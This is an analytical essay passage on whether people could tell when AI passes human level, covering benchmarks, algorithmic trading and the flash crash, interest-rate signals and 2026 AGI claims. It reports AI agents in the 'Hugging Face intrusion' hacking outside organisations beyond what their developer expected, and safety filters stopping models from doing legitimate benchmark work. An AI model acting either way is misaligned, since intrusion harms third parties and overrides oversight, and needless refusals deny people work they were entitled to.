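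Some work has no agreed outcome. In November METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. At present the simplest explanation is that the models have poorer judgement than the people who marked them. But if a later model became a better philosopher than the people marking it, it might disagree with them more often and receive a lower score. They could ask it to explain its ratings, and change their minds if the explanation was good. But they would have to tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one, and AI may be better at that too.

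Manheim's conclusion seems right for these abilities. People can still measure some effects of the work, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with changes of opinion, but this doesn't show whether the arguments were good.

### The crossings that benchmarks have shown

ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning unfamiliar puzzle games in few moves, provides the clearest example so far of AI passing people, and the change can be dated fairly closely. In July 2026, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning preserved, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. In September, Astra passed the official human baseline under similar conditions. OpenAI's publicly known models therefore passed both the average tester and the official baseline within a few months.

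The speed of that change is harder to interpret. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of actions, so a moderately inefficient model gets a very low score. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months therefore does not mean that AI became 125 times as intelligent.

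Some newer benchmarks show no comparable crossing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test with tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. The best model scored 12% in November, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. But a zero in law does not show that lawyers are better than the models until some lawyers have tried the same tasks within the same eight-hour limit.

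Low scores can also have causes other than low ability. A model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that cannot do it. Kan and colleagues think that safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models on GDPx by stopping them from doing some of the work. Without the three fields in which this happened, GPT-6 Astra rises from third place to first.

Showing that AI has passed humans at most or all tasks would require many benchmarks, each with a good human baseline. AGI Society says there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. A high average over the available benchmarks would not fill these gaps, because developers and testers have mostly chosen tasks that are easy to mark.

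Public benchmarks also miss models that developers have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

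## The comparison with automated financial markets

Financial markets are the closest precedent for machines taking over an activity in which nobody can see who is acting. Over several decades, software took over most trading. Most of the public supposedly did not notice, and a trader on an electronic exchange cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person. If all this is true, machines might take over other online activity without most people noticing. The evidence varies greatly between parts of the comparison, and none of it shows that machines trade better than people.

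### What software took over

In *algorithmic trading*, software decides what to buy and sell or carries out the orders. It might decide, for example, that a pension fund should hold more shares in Toyota. Carrying out, or executing, that order means finding sellers and splitting a large purchase into small ones so that the price does not jump.

The first task software took over was executing trades. Electronic systems began to replace traders shouting on exchange floors in the 1970s, according to The Economist's *The stockmarket is now run by computers, algorithms and passive managers*. In 1975 Jack Bogle founded Vanguard, which created the first index fund, a fund that holds the shares in an index. Quantitative ("quant") hedge funds, which use mathematical rules to choose investments, appeared in the following decade. Computers began running portfolios on a large scale only in the 2010s,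 according to The Economist's *The rise of the financial machines*.

The early figures in the table are commonly quoted estimates from Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government. The later ones come from The Economist's 2019 history.

| Date | What software did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | Executed trades on major European share exchanges | nearly 50% |
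| About 2011 | Executed trades on major American share exchanges | nearly 75% |
| 2019 | Executed share trades without human input | 80% |
| 2019 | Managed holdings of American shares | 35% by value |

The 35% overstates how much investment judgement has passed to machines, because most of it belongs to funds that follow an index and do not judge which companies are good. Quantitative firms managed roughly $2 trillion of a $31 trillion market, or about 6%. At some of those firms, people still made the final choice of trades.

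Recent figures mostly concern execution. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* describes a 2025 survey in which about 63% of hedge funds used algorithms for more than half of their trading. European investment firms execute about 35% of their volume this way, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich. This share is lower than the 2011 estimate for European exchanges, probably because it leaves out the specialist firms that trade fastest. In India, servers that trading firms keep in the National Stock Exchange's building accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). That figure measures algorithmic trading only indirectly, since firms can also run algorithms from elsewhere.

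### Whether anyone noticed

People who worked in finance noticed the change while it was happening. In December 2018 the hedge-fund manager Philippe Jabre wrote to his clients that computerised models had "imperceptibly replaced" traditional actors. He had noticed the change by then, even if it was too gradual to see from one day to the next.

Financial advisers also knew fairly early. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey from June 2010 in which over 80% of American advisers blamed that May's sudden market crash mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. High-frequency traders are firms that use programs to buy and sell at great speed for tiny gains. Ordinary savers may have known nothing about them, but they had little reason to find out who was executing their pension funds' orders.

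The claim about anonymity is the best supported. According to Foresight, a trader on most electronic exchanges never knows whether the other party is human. The exceptions are markets where two known parties negotiate privately. The Conversation reports that firms try to identify orders from the same algorithm so that they can predict its next move, and that programmers respond by disguising their algorithms.

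Although trading was anonymous, people still knew that machines had come to make most of the trades. A trader can know this without identifying any particular machine, just as a website can estimate how many of its accounts are automated without knowing which ones.

### People against software in an auction

The share of trades that software executes shows how widely firms use it. Finding out whether it trades better than people requires comparing their results. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports such a comparison, made at IBM in the first experiments to put people and trading programs in the same market.

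Most large exchanges use a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can announce a price at any time and anyone can accept the best offer so far. In laboratory versions, each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. If a buyer with a maximum of $1.50 pays $1.00 to a seller with a minimum of $0.20, the buyer gains $0.50 and the seller gains $0.80.

IBM ran six sessions, each with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs adjusted their prices in response to recent market activity. Because they could have acted much faster than people, the researchers made them pause between actions, for about one second in five of the sessions and five seconds in the other. New trades ended the pause early, and in the faster sessions so did new offers. Foresight gives the average results.

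| | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade | 7,358 | 10,381 |
| Efficiency | 87.6% | 102.6% |

The programs gained 41% more than the people and did better in every session. A group's efficiency is its gains as a percentage of what it would have gained if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. The programs could exceed 100% at the people's expense by buying below that price or selling above it. The programs' advantage surprised Das and colleagues because people had come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments without programs.

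*Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, a follow-up by De Luca and Cliff, tested newer programs and found that a strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive performed best. But these experiments had an artificial feature, which was that traders received all their orders at once. When the Foresight reviewers, who included De Luca and Cliff, released the orders gradually, the programs no longer had a clear lead.

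Researchers concluded that the software's earlier lead came mainly from speed. Speed matters for making money on an exchange, since a loss to a faster trader is still a loss, but it matters much less for judging what a company will be worth in ten years. The IBM experiment is therefore good evidence that software had surpassed its student-style laboratory opponents at quick bargaining, but not that it had surpassed professional investors at investing.

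Foresight also describes 18 sessions in which Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt tested whether knowing about the programs makes a difference. In a third of the sessions only people traded, in another third they traded alongside programs without knowing it, and in the rest they knew the programs were there. The market was more efficient when people knew, and less efficient than a market of people alone when they did not. So people who know that machines are present behave differently, even if they cannot tell which traders are machines.

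### A financial Turing test

In another experiment, players tried to tell genuine prices from an imitation. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, called it a financial "Turing test" for that reason, though the name may suggest that players were trying to recognise machine trading.

Players watched two moving price charts and clicked on the one they thought was real. The real chart replayed the past prices of an asset such as gold or the Nasdaq share index. To make the other chart, a computer shuffled the same price changes into a random order, so the charts differed only in the order of the changes. Players learned immediately whether each choice was right, and the best players won gift certificates of $10 or $25.

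Across eight contests, each with a different asset, 78 people made 8,015 choices and beat chance every time. In one of the harder contests, 26 people got 506 of 910 choices right, or 56%. Random guessing would do that well in only about one in 2,500 such contests. People who worked in finance did only slightly better than everyone else, choosing correctly 73.6% of the time compared with 72.2%.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues suspect that immediate feedback helped players learn to tell real price charts from shuffled ones, although they did not test a group without it. One player wrote that the charts seemed impossible to tell apart at first, but that a pattern quickly emerged. The real prices were smoother than the shuffled ones in some contests and rougher in others. A forum reader who suspects that a commenter is a machine rarely finds out whether the suspicion was right, and so has much less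 chance to learn.

The experiment compared real prices, from markets in which people and programs traded with each other, with shuffled prices that no trading had produced. It therefore does not show that people can spot algorithmic trading.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The table combines the official account, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, with details from *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

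| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consultancy Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
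| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:51 | The mutual fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fund had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. When other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, they raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, which made the fund's program sell faster. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

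Anyone watching the prices could see within minutes that something had gone wrong. The CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. But as Aldrich and colleagues point out, someone who looked only at the opening and closing prices would have seen no sign of the chaos.

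The explanation took much longer. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. For the preliminary findings alone, the staff collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares and millisecond-by-millisecond quotes for over 7,800 securities, as Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports.

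They concluded that the fund's huge sale had hit a market with nervous traders and few buyers. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". In 2015, the American government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which is placing orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete order records and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, because his orders were too far from the current price to have much effect. They supported the explanation from 2010, but also found that reports of trades in a large share fund had reached the market up to 90 seconds late. They could not tell whether this delay was a cause of the crash or a symptom. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had not started the crash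 but had made it worse, by taking the last contracts at the best prices before slower traders could.

People noticed the effects of the flash crash within minutes, but they waited months for an explanation and were still arguing about it six years later, even though trading is one of the best-recorded activities in the world. They had also noticed a malfunction. A program would not have caused such alarm by reliably buying shares a little more cheaply than any person could, so the flash crash is weak evidence that people would notice a machine because it was better than them.

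### Where the comparison fails

Investigators could reconstruct the flash crash because the exchange had kept records of every trade. The records Kirilenko and colleagues used include the time of each trade, the accounts on both sides and which side had accepted the other's price. Websites keep logs too, but if one operator runs accounts on five websites owned by different companies, each company holds only part of the record, and usually nobody has the authority to combine the parts.

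Exchanges also know who their members are. A regulator can require members to mark every algorithmic order, and can fine or expel those who do not. A forum can make a similar rule but will struggle to enforce it against anonymous accounts, as the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview showed.

Profit also gives traders a score, which most online activity lacks, but it identifies a better trader quickly only if that trader makes many trades. Suppose a fund beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points from year to year. After *n* years, the uncertainty in its average lead is 10/√*n* points, so the lead would take 100 years to reach twice the uncertainty. A high-frequency firm with a small advantage on each of 100,000 trades a day might be sure of it within a week.

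This makes it much easier to recognise superhuman execution than superhuman investing. Bryan Kelly, head of machine learning at the investment firm AQR, told The Economist that the firm had used machines to find patterns that seemed to beat the market for a while but "turned out to be spurious". An investor who forecasts monthly returns has only a few hundred past months to learn from. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said that a discovery stops being profitable once others make it too, so even a real advantage may disappear before anyone has confirmed it.

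On the whole, the history of trading supports the view that people would notice. People in the field knew that software was replacing them, even though they could not see it in any single trade. But they knew partly because someone counted the trades, and nobody keeps a similar count of arguments won or advice given online.

### Shiller's financial singularity

The Nobel laureate economist Robert Shiller doubts that machines will ever completely take over financial judgement. In his 2015 essay for the World Economic Forum, *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, he imagines a financial singularity as the point at which computers have worked out what drives markets, every asset has the right price, and people would do better to leave all investment decisions to a program.

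One familiar objection is Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's paradox. Prices are right only if clever investors work to correct them, but if prices were always right, those investors would earn nothing and would stop. Shiller finds this less convincing when computers do the work, since even a tiny profit would be enough to keep them running.

His own objection is that real markets are nowhere near this state. He thinks stories drive them, such as tales of a new era or a coming depression. He also thinks many seemingly rational people hold crazy theories, and everyone else has to reckon with these people because their trades move prices. His example is China's 2015 stock-market plunge, when news reports showed crowds trading on hunches and superstition. He also suggests that a program might copy Warren Buffett's past methods but lack Buffett's sense of when to switch methods.

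Shiller makes a good case that prices will not become perfect soon. But AI could become a better investor than any person without making prices perfect, and people's crazy theories would give it more mistakes to profit from. He also predicts that human judgement will drive markets "for the rest of our lives and beyond", which is much harder to support with evidence about how people traded in 2015.

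If a financial singularity arrived, profits would no longer help anyone recognise it. When every price is right, nobody can beat the market except by luck, so the best investor in history would get about the same results as someone who picked shares at random and took the same risks.

### Interest rates and the approach of AI

Prices might also help people anticipate powerful AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as AI that either makes the economy grow much faster or threatens humanity's survival. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information.

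The argument relies on a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

- *r* is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future simply because they are impatient.
- *θ* (theta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra pound half as much.
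- *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption per person.

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. With *θ* at 2, the same change in expected growth would raise the rate from 5% to 21%.

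Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates. If lenders think there is a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, they will want roughly 5 percentage points more interest to make up for the risk of never being able to spend the repayment. With growth at 2%, the rate would rise from 3% to about 8%.

Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument further in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), their reading is that, if we believe the markets, AGI is not coming for some time.

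### How much an interest rate can reveal

Low interest rates are better evidence against investors confidently expecting an AI boom than against their giving it a modest chance. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years, or stay at 2% for ten years and then rise to 10% for the next twenty. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, the 30-year real interest rate depends on how likely they think the boom is.

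| Chance of a boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of a boom raises the rate by only 0.3 points, because the bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people need the money. Someone who becomes enormously rich in a boom will hardly care about the repayment. Investors could therefore believe there was a 10% chance of the most dramatic economic change in history, and bond prices would hardly show it.

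Marginal Revolution objects that economic growth can take different forms, so faster growth need not raise interest rates. If growth means more of what people already buy, they will value each extra purchase less. But if AI is about to produce a drug that restores youth, people might save as much as they can to buy it, which would push rates down.

The argument also assumes that people who expect to be richer will set interest rates. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would want to save more, even if average consumption was about to rise sharply. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, since they can reason that their savings will matter only if humanity survives, and prepare for that case. A 5% annual risk of extinction should still make saving less attractive to them, but they may not take that into account.

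Even if the formula is right, the same interest rate can imply different growth expectations. With *ρ* at 1%, a real interest rate of 2.5% implies expected growth of 1.5% if *θ* is 1, but 3% if *θ* is 0.5. A sudden rise would be more informative, although heavier government borrowing could also cause one. To attribute a rise to AI, investors would need other evidence, such as rates rising on days when developers announced better models.

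Interest rates would reflect expected growth rather than AI's ability. If AI passed human ability at most tasks but firms took decades to reorganise around it, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, growth might rise so slowly that long-term rates barely moved. Rates could therefore be low even if AI had already passed human ability, as long as investors did not expect it to make people much richer soon.

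## The 2026 claims that AI has reached or passed the human level

In 2026, several of the most powerful people in the AI industry said that AI had already reached or passed the human level, although bond prices that year did not suggest that investors expected a singularity. The claims were public and partly about systems that outsiders could test, so they are a fair way to judge whether people can agree that AI has reached or passed that level.

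| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | Definition given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia | "We've achieved AGI" | AI that can create a $1 billion company |
| July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| Late July | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None |
| 3 September | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | "Welcome to the AGI era" | None |
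| 6 September | Jensen Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None |

### Musk and Altman on the singularity

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk wrote his sentence on X in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Live Science, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Altman made his claim on the Relentless podcast, in an episode released over the weekend of 25 July, and added "This is the moment." Both men run companies that sell AI. According to The Week, Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant.

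The claims were not entirely new either. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes Musk as saying in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman as saying four months later that we were past it. Demis Hassabis put humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" in May 2026. By the three men's accounts, humanity passed the point of no return in 2025, reached the foothills in May 2026 and arrived at the singularity that July.

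The Hugging Face intrusion was the most striking evidence, because OpenAI had not expected it. But Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Jon Crowcroft describes the attack as tedious, amateurish automation and blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly, which would make the intrusion better evidence of poor security than of exceptional AI ability.

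Altman expects the singularity to begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. It is hard to see what evidence could count against this account, since it fits a quiet month as well as a dramatic one. On 1 September, Musk made a prediction that is easier to check. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), he said that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work, meaning every task that does not involve physically changing the world. People can at least look then for a digital task that AI still cannot do.

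### Huang's first claim

Huang was the only one of the four to offer a definition, and only in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). He would count an AI agent that created a popular app worth a billion dollars, even if the business soon faded. R&D World reports that he conceded 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. According to TechSpot, his evidence was the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw.

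Building a billion-dollar company is a clear standard for AI but a poor one, because luck could satisfy it. Suppose 100,000 agents each launch an app, and each app has a one in 50,000 chance of becoming worth a billion dollars. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, even though any given agent would almost certainly fail. Comparing the agents with people would require comparing their success rates. Nobody had seen a success by September, when the analyst Gil Luria called an AI-built billion-dollar company "a hypothetical" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

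### Brockman and Huang on Astra

Brockman made his claim at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI offered benchmark scores and demonstrations in which Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. It also said Astra had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* summarises Brockman's case as the practical one that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work through the same software people use.

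When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one. He added that OpenAI had originally imagined a moment that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

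Huang was much less guarded three days later. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang replied that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips had been used to train Astra and promised that another 400,000 were coming. Those figures are evidence of what Astra cost, but little evidence of what it can do. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

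Brockman also had a product to sell, but he knew far more about Astra than Huang did and made the weaker claim. Others at OpenAI were even more reluctant. The company's official account did not mention AGI at the launch. According to the Hindustan Times, Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

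Investors had their first chance to respond on 8 September. Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead, which is a reason to buy shares in its partners whether or not Astra is AGI.

Basil Halperin, who helped develop the argument about interest rates, told Roytburg that bonds were a clearer signal. Real interest rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and he attributed part of the rise to spending on AI data centres. But Astra had added little to the rise, and rates were still far below what he would expect before a singularity. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term American government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

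### Comparing Astra with published tests

AGI Society said that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so on 10 September it compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The Next Web says that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition, but at the briefing he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Some of the tests had no results for Astra itself. AGI Society had to rely on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Other proposed tests need a body or a long trial. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the employment test requires it to do ordinary human jobs.

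Astra's scores on newer benchmarks range widely. Besides the near-perfect FrontierMath result, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 doctoral-level questions. Few people could answer more than a small fraction of these questions because they cover so many fields. Without a human baseline for each test, these scores cannot show whether Astra has surpassed people.

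AGI Society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

OpenAI's case relied partly on ARC Prize's benchmark, which gave ARC Prize more reason than most to welcome the claims. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had achieved AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned when it launched the benchmark, six months before Astra, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after the fact, as sceptics of AI are often accused of doing.

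The AI researcher Toby Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. The Australian Computer Society reports that he thinks the word "general" probably means that "there will never be a single test".

### Marcus's objections

Marcus responded by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang obviously does, but that does not make him wrong. Marcus had already made a more substantial objection to the singularity claims. He argued that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly rehire people later, which he calls the "Klarna effect". If such rehiring is common, AI is still failing at work that employers expected it to do.

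He also referred Huang to the ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. According to AGI Society, the two men specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Besides the Oscar-calibre screenplay, the tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

It is unclear which humans the list represents. Live Science says that the AI must match the best human experts, while Roytburg presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do. Most well-educated adults can follow a film, but hardly any could write one that wins an Oscar for its screenplay. Passing would be impressive evidence of AGI, but an AI that fails may still be as capable as a typical well-educated adult. Failure is therefore weak evidence against AGI, unless the definition requires AI to match the best expert in every field.

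In his own trial, Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

### People who think AGI has arrived

The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra meets a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for fixing the definition in advance, but it both wrote the definition and judged whether Astra met it, and it sells a report on the subject.

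Blaise Agüera y Arcas puts the date much earlier. He and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that he considers predicting text a special task because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world that the model can then attempt almost anything.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His remark to Musser could easily lead readers to underestimate Astra, since a machine that does nothing beyond Goertzel's abilities could still outperform most people. It could also lead them to overestimate Astra, since a machine could do many things faster than he does and still be unable to do many more that he finds easy.

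### The October proofs

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, which shifted the debate from general intelligence to the work of mathematicians. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman, also a mathematician, calls such predictions irresponsible.

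Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. He gives the example of fifth-degree equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve them, and Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's theory changed the whole of algebra. Klainerman expects people to go on producing ideas like Galois's for the foreseeable future.

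The distinction is reasonable, but it makes it much harder to date the moment AI passes the human level. A computer can check a formal proof in hours, whereas mathematicians took decades to appreciate Galois's work. If an AI produced an equally important theory next year, the leading experts might not agree on its importance until the 2040s.

### A panel of experts

OpenAI and Microsoft once had to decide how to determine whether AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), because money depended on it. Under their agreement of 28 October 2025, an expert panel would have to confirm AGI. According to Huxiu, that confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030.

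OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. If the payments had been 10% of $50 billion in annual revenue (invented figures), confirmation a year earlier would have been worth $5 billion to OpenAI. Neither company could be trusted to judge alone, which is presumably why they wanted a panel.

The panel never had to rule. According to Huxiu, the companies replaced these terms with fixed dates on 27 April 2026, so the payments now run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence for models and products until 2032, whatever OpenAI builds. Brockman's comment in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger fits this account. The fixed dates also meant that he could welcome reporters to the AGI era without risking the dispute over billions of dollars that a similar remark might have started a year earlier.

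A panel can settle a question under a contract even if the rest of the world disagrees with its decision. But it would not have identified an AGI that OpenAI chose not to declare.

### Written criteria for forecasts

Forecasters also need to know what will count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) to tell who was right. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question about the first general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach set scores in tests of knowledge and programming. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, counts AGI as existing when most of its panel agrees that it does.

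Under Metaculus's criteria, AI could qualify even if most experts denied that it was intelligent. Somebody would still have to run the tests, and an otherwise capable system that could not build the model car would not count. The institute's criterion avoids disputes about model cars, but it requires recognition, so an AGI that nobody recognised would not count as AGI.

A forecaster who answers the institute's question has to predict both when AI will meet the definition and when the panel will agree that it has. If she expects AI to meet the definition in 2035 and the panel to argue about it for four years, she should answer 2039. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will meet the definition this century, and a 90% chance that most of the panel would then agree in time, her answer should be 81%. Someone who reads only that figure cannot tell how much of her doubt is about the technology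 and how much is about the panel.

### What developers can measure

Developers see their systems before anyone else does. While the public was still arguing about Astra, OpenAI already had a more capable model, the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof. But early access has not led to agreement even within OpenAI, where Brockman thought AGI had arrived and Altman doubted that the word was useful.

Developers can make more progress by measuring something narrower. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. People may also still have plenty to do on the projects Claude leads, which would make the gain smaller.

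The staff who later told METR that an internal model made them about 12 times as productive were making a very different claim. By the same calculation, AI would have to do about 92% of the work to speed up the whole research process twelvefold. Their model was newer, and individual tasks can speed up far more than a whole project. Still, a company that relied on its employees' impressions would probably announce much too soon that AI had reached the human level.

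If Claude's share kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in early 2027. But two readings are too few to tell whether the rise is steady, and Anthropic chose the definition of "leads". No independent organisation publishes a comparable series, so outsiders would have to trust the company's date.

Klainerman thinks the singularity requires a system that could keep improving itself without people. He distinguishes this from programs that improve parts of themselves under human direction. AlphaEvolve, for instance, has found better versions of algorithms used to train the language model it runs on, but people built the framework in which it searches. Anthropic's percentage does not measure whether a system could keep improving without people, so even a much higher share would not satisfy him.

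### Facts and definitions

Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. A business commentator on Mondaq divides AGI into four thresholds. He thinks AI has met the one for reasoning but is a long way from the one for acting in the world. He also thinks that AI only mimics inner experience, and that moral and social behaviour is "not even on the agenda". He can therefore accept the same facts throughout and agree with Brockman about reasoning and with Marcus about nearly everything else.

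Asking what people would bet on can separate the two kinds of disagreement. Brockman and Marcus might both bet that Astra will not write an Oscar-winning screenplay this year. If so, they agree about its screenwriting and disagree only about whether AGI requires that skill. They might well bet differently on whether companies that replace staff with Astra will have to rehire them within a year, and employment records could be used to check who was right.

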